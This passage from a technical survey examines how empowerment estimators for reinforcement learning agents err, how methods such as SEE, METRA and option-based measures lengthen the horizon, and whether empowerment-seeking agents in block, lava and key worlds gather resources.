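The agent goes to the familiar state, which is really 0.42 bits worse, because it knows that state better.

Very little experience might correct this. Suppose the decoder works by counting, starting with a count of 1 for every action. After $k$ trials of each action, it gives the right one a probability of $(k+1)/(k+4)$, which is 0.7 after six trials. A seventh trial of each would raise the estimate to 1.54 bits and reverse the preference, but the agent never runs those trials because it has gone to the other state. A state where the agent has never tried any action gets an estimate of zero, the same as the bottom of a pit.

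A longer planning horizon doesn't help, because the planner treats its current estimates as fixed. It assumes the unfamiliar state will yield 1.49 bits per step for as long as the agent stays there, and doesn't account for how a visit would improve the decoder. Even an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which would cross a long corridor to reach a known high-empowerment state, stays away from one whose empowerment its decoder still underestimates.

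An error can also preserve the ranking of all the states and still change a planner's behaviour. Suppose an agent in a room with 12 lamps could go to a hall with 40, but only through a passage where it controls 8. Compared with staying in the room, its empowerment would be 4 bits lower at each step in the passage and 28 bits higher at each step in the hall. By the earlier formula for corridors, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should accept a passage of up to 206 steps. If it estimates empowerment by comparing 1,024 candidates, its estimates for the passage, the room and the hall are 7.81, 9.76 and 10.00 bits. The order is right, but the estimated loss is 1.95 bits and the estimated gain is 0.24, so the longest passage it accepts is 11 steps. A greedy agent wouldn't be affected, because it only uses the order.

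### Decoders that are unsure about new places

Skill-learning researchers ran into the first of these problems in practice several years ago. Their methods maximize effective empowerment, so their results show how far the learned skills take an agent, not which states it seeks out. But an agent that uses such skills to estimate potential empowerment will also miss whatever those skills fail to reach.

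In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) analysed an agent learning $N$ skills with perfect estimates of every distribution its behaviour produces. They found that the agent can earn a reward of up to $\log N$ in a state it already knows, but earns zero in one it has never visited. With 16 skills, moving from a known state to a new one can therefore lower the reward by 4 bits at once. The same holds whether the agent learns to infer the skill from the state or learns a forward model that predicts the state from the skill.

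They also ran both kinds of method in a maze with narrow passages. Most of the skills took the agent to different parts of the first room and kept it there. Together, the skills reached no more of the maze than an untrained policy with random weights, so training had only divided among the skills the states that the agent already reached without training.

To fix this, Campos and colleagues separated exploration from skill learning. Their method first obtains a broad sample of states, then assigns each skill a region, and only then trains the skills to reach their regions. It covered the maze much better while maximizing the same mutual information. The skills had stayed in the first room because of how the agent searched for a maximum, not because the objective required it. But the method needs another source for the sample of states, such as a separate exploration policy or a list of valid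 states.

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, kept learning and exploration together and changed the reward. A decoder can be unsure for two reasons: different skills may really lead to the same state, or it may have too little data about that state. Ordinary skill learning penalizes both equally, although the agent can cure a lack of data just by going back. Strouse and colleagues trained several decoders and added a bonus, called DISDAIN, for their disagreement:

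$$r_{\text{bonus}} = H\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i(\cdot\mid s)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big(q_i(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $M$ decoders. Suppose two decoders are each certain about the skill but name different ones. Their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, each has an entropy of zero on its own, and the bonus is 1 bit. If two skills really do overlap and both decoders give an even split, the two terms cancel and there is no bonus.

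The test world was a grid of four rooms with 104 states. The agent started in a corner and ran each skill for 20 steps, long enough to reach all but one of the states, so it could learn at most 103 distinguishable skills. Agents without the bonus learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room, while agents with it explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many, with the best runs reaching about 90. These figures come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. Thirty skills are 4.9 bits and 90 are 6.5, so an underestimate of 1.6 bits was enough to keep the agent mostly in the first room.

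A simple bonus for rarely visited states worked about as well as DISDAIN in the four rooms. In 57 Atari games, where counting visits isn't practical, DISDAIN increased the number of skills, but a popular general-purpose novelty bonus didn't help significantly. Strouse and colleagues suggest this is because skill learning keeps changing its own reward, whereas the novelty bonus was designed for rewards that stay the same.

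*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) criticizes bonuses of this kind as consumable. The first skills to reach a new region supply the data that makes the decoders agree, so the bonus may be gone before other skills can follow. This makes such bonuses less effective in large worlds.

### Skills that differ by a twitch

Even an agent with a good decoder and no bias against new places may have little incentive to travel, because mutual information depends on whether outcomes can be told apart, and a small difference between them is enough.

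Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, showed this with the simulated Ant robot. When the decoder is a normal distribution with unit variance, the information objective comes down to

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|z-\mu(s)\|^2\big]+\text{constant}$$

where $z$ is the skill's code and $\mu(s)$ is the decoder's guess. The decoder can satisfy this by translating the angles of the robot's joints into codes. Each skill then only has to strike its own pose, which is much easier to learn than walking. The continuous version of DIAYN did exactly that: its skills were postures held in place.

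Researchers had often got around this by showing the decoder only the robot's horizontal position, which forces the skills to travel but requires someone to decide in advance what matters. Park, Choi and colleagues instead built distance into the reward. Their method, LSD, trains a map $\phi$ from states to internal coordinates and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\|x-y\|$$

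for every pair of states $x$ and $y$. The constraint stops the map from magnifying small differences, so the agent can score more only by changing its state more. The skills then travelled across the plane in many directions without any hint about which coordinates to use.

Ordinary distance between states means little when the state is a camera image. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore measured distance in time, as the smallest number of steps from one state to another. They constrained $\phi$ to move by at most 1 unit per step. To their knowledge, the resulting method was the first of its kind to learn varied ways of moving a four-legged and a humanoid robot from pixels alone.

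The change affects how far an agent goes. Suppose one skill goes left and the other goes right. Their mutual information is 1 bit whether they end up 1 step from the start or 100. METRA's score rises from 1 to 100 over the same range, so its agent always gains by going further. A METRA agent's long journeys therefore aren't evidence that empowerment by itself would send an agent that far.

Later work has narrowed the gap between the two objectives. According to Ji and colleagues, METRA's objective for training $\phi$ approximates a mutual information to second order. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 method, contrastive successor features, estimates mutual information directly but keeps METRA's way of scoring a skill, $z^\top(\phi(s')-\phi(s))$. With this score, a decoder can identify a skill only if the agent moves in a consistent direction in the internal coordinates. SEE uses the same estimator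 and score, so how far its agents travel depends partly on the form of the decoder, which the definition of empowerment does not specify.

### Unlimited control in a tiny space

Even a perfect estimate can produce the posing robot's behaviour. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable skills can fit into an arbitrarily small region of a continuous state space. In their construction, each of $K$ skills takes the agent in one step to a different state, where it stays, and all $K$ states lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of one point. As in Garg and colleagues' case of closely spaced paths, the information is $\gamma\log K$, whatever the size of $\epsilon$. With a continuous range of skills, it is infinite.

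Such control can be almost worthless. Ji and colleagues show that if the reward changes by at most 1 unit per unit of distance, the returns of the $K$ skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$. For example, an agent with a million skills inside a radius of one millimetre and a discount factor of 0.99 has 19.7 bits of empowerment. But if distance is measured in metres, choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains it at most 0.002 units of reward.

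In finite worlds, the same paper gives a more favourable result. If random rewards treat all states alike, an agent that can pick the best of its skills earns on average at least about half as much reward as it has information in nats. This guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous worlds with smooth rewards. (The construction shows that such worlds exist, not that they are typical, though nearly noise-free robot simulators come close.)

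The remedy is to blur small differences. Garg and colleagues add noise to the agent's actions, while SEE adds it to the states on which it trains the decoder. To see what this does, suppose an agent can place an object anywhere along a line of length $w$, and the decoder reads the position with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. When $w$ is much larger than $\sigma$, the agent's control is roughly

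$$E\approx\log_2\frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}}$$

| Noise in the reading | Control from a 1 cm twitch (bits) | Control from a 20 m range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 4.6 | 15.6 |
| 5 centimetres | about 0.01 | 6.6 |

Walking gives more control than twitching in every row, but the estimate barely reflects the difference when there is little noise. With 1 micrometre of noise, an ideal decoder that compares 1,024 candidates can recover more than 9 of its maximum 10 bits from the twitch. Crossing 20 metres can then add less than 1 bit to the estimate, and twitching is far easier to learn. With 5 centimetres of noise, the twitch gives practically no control.

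In its robot tasks, SEE uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the arena and 0.01 for a gripper that handles blocks. The designer's choice of these values determines what counts as control. With noise of 5 centimetres, for example, the ability to thread a needle would not count.

### SEE against older methods

Ji and colleagues tested SEE, VIM and LatentGCE on three continuous tasks. All three estimate potential empowerment and train a policy to seek it, so, unlike the skill-learning experiments, these tests show which states the agent goes to.

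In Ant, the robot starts in a corner of a walled arena, and the measure covers control over all 42 state features, including the robot's joints and a ball. AntSoccer uses the same arena, but the measure covers only the ball's position. In BuilderBench, a gripper starts across a play area from three blocks, and the measure covers only the blocks' positions.

In each SEE episode, the policy that seeks empowered states runs for 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill runs for 300 steps from where the agent ends up. Ji and colleagues measured the agent's distance to the centre, the ball or the blocks after the first 100 steps and averaged it over 128 randomized episodes. They trained SEE and LatentGCE with five random seeds and VIM with three.

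| Task | SEE | VIM | LatentGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Went to the centre and stayed there | Barely moved | Barely moved |
| AntSoccer | Went to the ball | Barely moved | Reached the ball only sometimes |
| BuilderBench | Went to the blocks and stayed close | Disturbed the blocks but didn't stay | Disturbed the blocks but didn't stay |

When LatentGCE's agent did reach the ball, it sometimes reduced its own control over the ball by kicking it into a corner of the arena. Walls there block three quarters of the directions in which the ball could roll, which would lower empowerment by about 2 bits if control were otherwise equal.

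The two older methods, VIM and LatentGCE, more likely failed to move because of how they estimated empowerment or learned from it than because empowerment is a local drive. SEE pursued potential empowerment over the same features and crossed the arena. However, the older methods' measures differed from SEE's because they used open-loop action sequences, 30 steps long for VIM and 100 for LatentGCE.

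Ji and colleagues also had to reimplement both methods because neither had complete public code. They checked their versions on a pendulum and a ball in a box, using one seed per map. LatentGCE found the most empowered states in both environments, while VIM failed to find them in either. Ji and colleagues say this matches what Zhao and colleagues reported. The VIM agent's stillness in Ant is therefore weak evidence about what a well-tuned version could do.

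The trips SEE's agent made were fairly short relative to its horizons. It had 100 steps to complete them, and both horizons were about 100 steps. In AntSoccer, the robot started four-fifths of the way from its usual corner to the ball. These results show that the estimates are good enough to guide an agent within its horizons, but they don't show what happens beyond them.

### Changing one part of SEE at a time

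Ji and colleagues also tested variants of SEE with parts removed or replaced, using three seeds for each, and the results match several of the errors described above.

One variant trained the skills only from the usual starting state, not from the states the empowerment-seeking policy had reached. It still learned meaningful skills from that starting state, but the empowerment-seeking policy ended far from the centre in Ant and far from the blocks in BuilderBench, and achieved little in Crafter. As the example of the unfamiliar state would suggest, the agent had no experience of running skills from the states it was supposed to compare.

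A second variant replaced the difference $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ in the decoder with a network that could combine the two states in any way. In AntSoccer, the ball then visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version, and the finished skills barely moved the ball. In Ant, this variant gave higher estimates but its skills covered less ground, so a designer comparing only the estimates would have chosen the worse decoder. In BuilderBench, the agent still reached the blocks with this variant.

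The third variant estimated conditional rather than joint information. It copied the state in which a skill began, ran new skills from that copy, and trained the decoder only on those runs. In Ant, the agent hardly moved, but the estimates were high because the decoder picked up tiny perturbations. In BuilderBench, the variant did about as well as standard SEE. In AntSoccer, it approached the ball but kicked it less far.

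Conditional information gave the best overall results in Crafter and is SEE's default. The looser joint version also earned high scores, but its empowerment estimates collapsed. Conditional information, the more faithful estimator, worked when it covered 2 ball coordinates, 9 block coordinates or the 12 features of the Crafter inventory. It failed only in Ant, where it covered 42 features of the robot and its surroundings. With so many continuous features, the agent has many more ways to be distinguishable without going anywhere.

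The last comparison concerns the normalizing term, which SEE usually phases in during training. Whether the term was absent, phased in or present throughout made little difference in the robot tasks but a large difference in Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter. Success there was measured by how many of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, the agent completed per episode. The agent was not directly rewarded for any of them.

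| Normalizing term | Achievements per episode | Is the final estimate meant to be a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Present throughout | Far fewer than the others | Yes |
| Phased in | 7 to 8 | Yes |
| Absent throughout | More than 9 | No |

The agent that used the properly normalized reward from the start therefore did the least, and the one whose reward was never a valid bound did the most. But a valid estimate doesn't by itself keep an agent from doing more. The phased-in version finished training on the same normalized reward and reached a much higher estimate of empowerment, so the agent that used this reward throughout had missed skills that would have scored higher on it. That agent was stuck, much like the agents that never left the first of four rooms, and better exploration could free it without changing the objective.

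### Errors that send the agent further

An agent's range shrinks when it is uncertain about new places, when its empowerment estimate has a ceiling, or when its decoder rewards twitches. LatentGCE's mistake with the ball misdirected the agent without changing its range much. The unnormalized reward in Craftax-Classic is the clearest case so far of an error that makes an agent do more.

Because the raw score has no ceiling, a skill's score can keep rising as it changes the inventory further, even after the decoder has identified the skill with near certainty. This error therefore pushes the agent towards larger inventory changes. However, it increased the number of different things the agent did by only one or two per episode, and Ji and colleagues didn't test whether it also led to longer journeys or larger stockpiles.

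Random errors can also lengthen an agent's journeys, because a planner heads for the place with the highest estimated empowerment on its map. Suppose 100 places have the same true empowerment, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The highest estimate will be 0.5 bits too high on average. That is as large as the gain at the end of the first corridor, for which an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept 97 steps of reduced empowerment. The overestimate grows with the number of places, reaching about 0.77 bits with 10,000. A greedy agent is much less affected, since it compares only a few neighbouring places at a time.

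This can still happen with an estimator that is a lower bound in expectation, because the agent picks the highest of many estimates, and that one can be too high even if each estimate is at or below the true value on average. SEE's value network can also overestimate where it has little data.

What the agent does next depends on whether it learns from the visit. If it corrects the estimate on arrival, it heads for the state with the next-highest estimate, and the errors work like an exploration bonus that fades with experience. It may explore widely and find resources that an agent with cautious estimates would never have found. If it doesn't correct the estimate, it stays at the end of the corridor with no more control than it had at the start.

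## Methods that lengthen the measurement horizon

Measurement horizons are short mostly because an exact calculation usually has to compare every action sequence, which takes a lot of computation. Methods that avoid listing every sequence can have much longer horizons. SEE's skills already give it a horizon of about 100 steps, and other methods could reach further. But these methods count only some of the reachable outcomes, or depend on behaviours or recordings that someone has to supply.

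### Keeping a few sequences and extending them

*Impoverished Empowerment* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2011) proposed a way to measure empowerment over a longer horizon. The agent starts with all its $n$-step action sequences, as usual, but keeps only the few that contribute most to its empowerment. It then extends each of these by another $n$ steps, selects again, and repeats.

Suppose an agent with five actions keeps 16 sequences after every 5 steps. It compares 3,125 sequences in the first round and 16 times as many, or 50,000, in each later round. After 20 rounds it has looked 100 steps ahead and compared just under a million sequences, whereas a full list of 100-step sequences would have about $10^{70}$ entries.

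The drawback is that 16 sequences can carry at most 4 bits. On the open grid, full empowerment grows from 5.93 bits at 5 steps to 14.3 bits at 100, but this agent's estimate stays at 4 bits. A long hallway one cell wide has 11 cells within 5 steps and 21 within 10. The estimate there also reaches 4 bits by the second round, so the agent can't use it to distinguish the hallway from the open grid, even though it now looks 20 times as far.

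The effective horizon may be shorter than the number of steps suggests. Without noise, any 16 different destinations are equally good, and 25 cells lie within 3 steps of the start, so the selection could choose sequences that end near the start in every round. Salge and colleagues note that a little noise helps, because sequences with neighbouring destinations then have overlapping results, and the selection favours ones that end further apart.

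Selection can also discard walks that prepare for later actions. If the sensor measures only position, a walk that picks up a key and one that leaves it behind can produce the same reading. The agent keeps only one of the two, so it may discard the walk with the key long before the key becomes useful.

In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv later studied agents playing Pac-Man and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They grouped action sequences into strategies by how much their sets of possible future states overlapped, and combined this grouping with a prediction of future utility in a measure called soft-horizon empowerment. Such grouping could protect the walk with the key, provided the agent looks far enough ahead for the two walks' futures to differ.

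### Mixing short and long horizons

A longer horizon is no use if it makes every state look alike. This is the problem that discounted empowerment, from *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, addresses. It replaces the single horizon with a weighted sum over many:

$$E_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,E_{k+1}(s)$$

Here $E_{k+1}$ is empowerment over $k+1$ steps, and $\lambda$ gives longer horizons less weight. Schneider and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$ and $H=32$, so the longest horizon is 33 steps, but the weighted average horizon is about 13.

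Horizons long enough to saturate add the same amount everywhere. The shorter ones still distinguish between states, so the sum doesn't go flat.

But the sum can also be highest in the same states as a short-horizon measure. In the building with four rooms and a central crossing, 32-step empowerment is about 1.6 bits higher at the crossing than in the middle of a room. Discounted empowerment is higher in the middle of the room, by a weighted average of about 0.9 bits, because empowerment is higher there at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, and horizons of up to 20 steps have almost four fifths of the weight.

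Discounting doesn't reduce computation either, because the agent needs its empowerment at every horizon up to the longest. In a deterministic gridworld, it can compute these values by counting reachable cells. In a noisy gridworld with five actions, the longest horizon alone involves about $10^{23}$ action sequences. Schneider and colleagues used 5-step empowerment in their noisy gridworld, where one move in five went sideways.

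One study tested whether seeking empowerment prepares an agent for later tasks. It computed the empowerment of every state in a gridworld, trained a policy with empowerment as the reward, and then retrained the policy to reach a particular goal. For each of two simple learning algorithms, it repeated this for every possible goal with five random seeds, for a total of 835 retraining runs per algorithm.

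When trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them, the pre-trained policies learned to reach goals from less data than untrained ones, not counting the 16 million steps of pre-training. The advantage shrank when the measurement horizon was too short or too long. Discounted empowerment performed well without a search for the best horizon, and the exact value of $\lambda$ made little difference.

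Schneider and colleagues also pre-trained a policy to follow the distribution that achieves the maximum in the empowerment formula. This policy also learned faster than an untrained one, but more slowly than the policy that sought empowered states.

DQN, which learns the value of each action, learned faster after pre-training and ended up performing better. Pre-training helped less with an actor-critic method, which learns to predict rewards as well as choose actions, and gave no clear gain with PPO, a more advanced method of the same kind.

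These tests measured how useful a policy was as a starting point. The agent could only move around, so the tests provide little evidence of how much it would do to acquire something.

### Choosing among longer behaviours

An agent can also look further by choosing among whole behaviours instead of single moves. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a behaviour an option: a policy together with a rule for when to stop. If the agent chooses $m$ options in a row, its empowerment is

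$$E_m^{\text{opt}}(s)=\max_{p(o_1,\ldots,o_m)} I(O_1,\ldots,O_m;\,S_{\text{end}}\mid s)$$

where $O_1,\ldots,O_m$ are the chosen options and $S_{\text{end}}$ is the sensor reading when the last one stops. The formula has the same form as before, but each choice may now last many steps.

Suppose an agent on the open grid has five options: walk 50 cells in one of the four directions, or wait for 50 steps. Three choices cover 150 steps and give only $5^3=125$ sequences to compare.

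| What the agent chooses | Steps covered | Sequences to compare | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 single moves | 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 3 options of 50 steps | 150 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 150 single moves | 150 | about $10^{105}$ | 45,301 | 15.47 |

Once the agent knows where each option leads, three options take no more computation than three moves. They also give the same number of outcomes, spread over a grid 50 times as coarse.

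The longer reach can reveal distant features. If a wall stands just beyond the hundredth cell to the north, a third walk north leaves the agent in place, and the number of outcomes falls from 25 to 24. A measure over three single moves couldn't detect the wall from the same starting cell.

But the agent can still miss something much closer, such as a pushable box 20 cells to the east and 30 to the north. None of the 125 sequences touches the box, so it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, even if the sensor reports its position. The box could add to it if the agent had an option for going to the box and pushing it. What the agent values therefore depends on which options it has, as well as on how far they reach.

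To compute this kind of empowerment, the agent has to predict where a chain of options will end. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, provide a way to do this. For each option, they compute the probability of every possible ending: the state the agent ends up in, how long it takes, and whether it has reached its goal or violated a constraint. Leaving out the timing, two options combine as

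$$K_{12}(s''\mid s)=\sum_{s'}K_2(s''\mid s')\,K_1(s'\mid s)$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ give the probabilities of ending in each state. The agent doesn't have to simulate the individual moves again for every chain.

In Ringstrom and Schrater's example, a honey badger has to take honey and flowers to a friend. Along the way, it has to drink from a lake to stay alive and find a key to open a mountain door. Their method tracks the animal's position, hydration and completed tasks separately, so it doesn't need one enormous table for all the combinations. They propose empowerment as a way for such an agent to justify its choice of goals. The benefits of water and keys may be many steps away, and an agent with suitable options could count those benefits from the start.

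Long chains can fail, however. If each option succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of three succeeds about 73% of the time and a chain of ten only about 35%. Suppose 125 three-option chains lead to 125 different places when they succeed, and any failure leaves the agent in the same pit. The agent's empowerment is then 5.08 bits, compared with 6.97 if the chains never failed.

A hierarchy of skills can lengthen the horizon further. In *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), Levy and colleagues train skills at several levels, with each level choosing goals for the one below. If every level makes five choices, four levels cover $5^4=625$ steps. With five options per choice, each level has 3,125 possible sequences from a given state, whereas a flat sequence of 625 moves with five options each has about $10^{437}$. The top level still makes only five choices, so it can distinguish at most 3,125 outcomes,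 or 11.6 bits.

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily give an agent more incentive to acquire things. Suppose an agent in a lobby has 18 options: wait, go to a hook and take the key if it is there, or try to enter any of 16 locked rooms. Without the key, trying to enter a room leaves the agent in the lobby. The agent can't lose the key, and its sensor reports only its location.

If the agent measures empowerment over one choice, it has 1 bit in the lobby without the key and 4.17 bits with it. Over two choices, it can fetch the key and then enter a room, so it has 4.17 bits either way and no longer has a reason to take the key. The earlier limit on what an errand can add still applies, but it is counted in choices instead of steps, and an option that covers the whole errand counts as one choice.

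### Joining short recordings into long estimates

The most recent of these methods is the estimator that Garg and colleagues published in October 2026. It learns from recordings of an agent and doesn't need labels showing what the agent was trying to do.

The method replaces the action sequence with a choice among 50 skills. For each skill $z$, a network learns $M_z(s,a\to v)$, the probability that an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the skill will be in state $v$ at a random stopping time. It uses the rule

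$$M_z(s,a\to v)=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[M_z(s'\to v)\big]+\begin{cases}1-\gamma & \text{if } v=s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent stops immediately with probability $1-\gamma$. Otherwise it moves to the next state $s'$, and the rest of the prediction is the network's prediction from $s'$. This is temporal-difference learning, which trains the estimate for one moment to agree with the estimate for the next.

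It allows the network to join recordings. Suppose one recording goes from a door to a staircase and another from the staircase to a cellar. Training on the second teaches the network to predict that some skill leads from the staircase to the cellar, and training on the first extends this prediction back to the door. The network can then predict a trip from the door to the cellar, even though no recording contains one.

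With Garg and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the measurement horizon is about 100 steps, although each training example contains only one move. If every recording were 10 steps long, about 90% of stopping times would fall after the recording ended. A method that took its future states from the same recording would miss these.

But the network learns from its own predictions, so an error in its prediction at the staircase spreads to its prediction at the door. If each update adds an error $\varepsilon$, the errors can accumulate to about $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ here. With 50 skills, the estimate also can't exceed 5.64 bits however long the horizon is, even though an agent on the open grid has 14.3 bits of empowerment over 100 steps.

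While the network learns these distributions, Garg and colleagues train the skills to lead to distinguishable futures. A penalty keeps the skills' actions close to the recorded ones, because the network's predictions about unfamiliar actions would be unreliable.

The strength of this penalty can determine whether the estimate gives an object any value. In a simulated soccer arena, the estimate normally peaked around the ball, but it dipped there when Garg and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong. The recordings near the ball mostly showed the robot dribbling, so the penalty pushed every skill towards dribbling and made the skills hard to tell apart. An agent trained with such a strong penalty could avoid a resource because the recorded agent had used it in only one way.

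Garg and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no exact values to compare them with. In an ant maze, the estimate was highest at two corridor junctions and fell in dead ends. In a maze with teleporters, it dropped sharply at the entrances, where the agent has no control over where it goes next.

In the block task, estimated empowerment rose as a robot arm approached and grasped the block, fell when the arm lifted it, and rose again as the arm put it down and let go. The gripper has to stay closed to hold a block, which leaves the arm with fewer ways to affect the future. A greedy agent following these values might stay beside the block without carrying it anywhere, since having a resource within reach can give the agent more empowerment than holding it.

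Garg and colleagues also adapted four existing estimators to work from recordings.

| Estimator | What it measures control over the future by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive features | A single recorded action | Captured broad patterns, but noisily |
| Contrastive, with imitated actions | A single action | Failed to produce a comparable map |
| Donsker-Varadhan | A single action | Produced virtually unbounded estimates |
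| DADS | A choice of skill | Reached its ceiling almost everywhere |

The new method's maps look clearly better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from joining recordings. Three of the four alternatives measured the effect of one action, not of a skill the agent follows for many steps. The contrastive estimator with imitated actions also compared only eight candidates at a time, so its estimates could never exceed 3 bits.

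Finally, Garg and colleagues used their empowerment estimates to guide exploration. As an agent learned to reach goals, they gave it a bonus based on the highest empowerment in its current trajectory. This bonus let the agent visit a highly empowered state and move on, whereas adding empowerment directly to the reward could have kept it in such states. They reduced the bonus to zero over the first half of training.

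Garg and colleagues tested the bonus on nine combinations of task and recordings, with five seeds for each. The agent did better with the bonus than without it in five combinations, and the bonus made little difference in the other four. Those four included both versions of the soccer task, even though the empowerment estimate correctly picked out the ball. For each combination, they reported the best of three bonus strengths, which somewhat favours the bonus. The agent was also pursuing given goals, so the experiment doesn't show where it would go if it were maximizing only empowerment.

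### Language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models that act as agents, for example by using software tools. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2026), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner use records of what such agents did to estimate how much control they have. According to Garg and colleagues, who adapted the method as one of their baselines, it uses contrastive learning to estimate effective empowerment. A high score therefore means that an agent's actions carried a lot of information into later states, but not that the agent was trying to increase its empowerment or would give anything up to do so.

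*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) adapts a technique for selecting among a language model's sampled answers to robots. The agent samples several actions from its policy, scores them for empowerment, and is more likely to choose those with higher scores. A setting controls how strongly the scores affect the choice, so the agent can explore more or less without retraining its policy.

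Kobayashi tested the method on simulated walking and running and reported better performance. The method changes how strongly empowerment influences each action, but it doesn't lengthen the measurement horizon, which is chosen separately.

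## Resource gathering and survival in experiments

Several teams have run empowerment-maximizing agents in worlds with things to pick up, build with or eat, and many of these agents gathered something. But an agent that picks up an adjacent brick and uses it two steps later provides little evidence of a drive to accumulate resources over long distances and times. An agent that passed three tests would provide better evidence.

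An agent passes the duration test if it keeps a resource for longer than its measurement horizon. If it uses the resource sooner, the measure could already count that use when the agent picked the resource up. It passes the cost test if it gives up some empowerment to get the resource. Otherwise it may have come across the resource just by moving to the best neighbouring state each time. It passes the neutrality test if its designer did not single out resources as what the measure counts. If an agent's sensor reports only how much wood it has, its interest in wood comes from the choice of sensor.

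Most of the evidence comes from four experiments. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let agents rebuild a world made of blocks. Mohamed and Rezende placed their agents in environments with boxes, keys, lava and a predator. The agent in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* has to eat to stay alive. Ji and colleagues ran SEE in the survival game Craftax-Classic.

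| Experiment | Measurement horizon | How the agent plans | Empowerment values | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salge and colleagues | 15 steps | One move ahead | Estimated from 1,000 random sequences | The agent's position |
| Mohamed and Rezende | 5 steps | One move ahead | Estimated with VIM | Everything the agent observes |
| *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* | 5 steps | No discounted planning | Exact, for rounded beliefs | Position, energy and signals about food |
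| Ji and colleagues | About 20 steps | Learned policy, about 20 steps | Estimated with SEE | 12 inventory features |

### Staircases and bridges

Salge and colleagues based their world on the computer game Minecraft. The agent can walk in four directions, take or place a block in any of six adjacent positions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. These twelve actions allow about $1.5\times10^{16}$ sequences of 15 steps. The agent tries 1,000 random sequences in its model of the world, counts the different places where they end, and takes the logarithm of that number.

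This estimate never exceeds the exact value, because the agent can reach every place it counts. But it misses places that few sequences lead to. The agent has a 63% chance of finding a place where one random sequence in 1,000 ends, and less than a 10% chance if only one in 10,000 ends there.

In the first experiment, agents with three different bodies followed the same rule, and each took 1,000 actions on a plot of earth three blocks wide and three long. Only the agent that could climb, one block at a time, built anything. It usually dug down and used the blocks it had removed to build staircases to the top of the world. A flying agent had no use for blocks, so it dug them out and destroyed them. The third could neither climb nor fly, and it usually left the ground alone because a hole would have trapped it.

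(The third agent's estimate still counted the places at the bottom of holes that it never dug. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return.)

In a typical run, the climber's estimate rose steadily, apart from sampling noise, until about turn 700. The climber then stayed at the top of its staircase for the remaining 300 turns, or 20 times its measurement horizon. If a staircase counts as a resource, the climber passes the duration test. It also passes the neutrality test, since the sensor reported only its position and blocks mattered only for the movement they allowed. But there is no sign that it gave up empowerment to build the staircase. The experiment can't show whether the climber would have hoarded blocks, because it could carry only one.

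In the second experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of its world, and the agent would die if it stood next to lava. Nearly every agent immediately took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. The agent chose these actions one at a time. Salge and colleagues think that each step raised empowerment by itself, because holding a block gave the agent more options and placing the block added still more. If so, the bridge doesn't show that the agent would accept a temporary loss of empowerment for a later gain.

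Sampling may have created much of this incentive to build. If crossing takes four particular actions in a row, the chance that at least one of 1,000 random sequences begins with them is about 5%. After the agent takes the first action, the chance that a sequence begins with the remaining actions rises to 44%, and after the second to 99.9%. The real chances are higher, because a sequence can also cross later on. The estimate therefore rises as the agent gets closer to finishing the bridge, which could give a greedy agent a reason to keep building. An exact 15-step count would include the far side from the beginning, so in such a small world it would barely change when the agent picked up the block.

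### Boxes, keys and food

Mohamed and Rezende's method allows for a planner such as Q-learning, but their agent acted greedily in these experiments. They mention planning over a longer future as a natural improvement.

The agent worked from images, and its empowerment measure covered everything in them. Mohamed and Rezende present this as an advantage over earlier work, in which a designer had to decide whether the sensor data should include a box. Their empowerment maps agree with the earlier results for fixed and movable boxes. In a room with a row of four movable boxes, empowerment was highest around the row.

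In another experiment, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key before the agent had it, and close to the door afterward.

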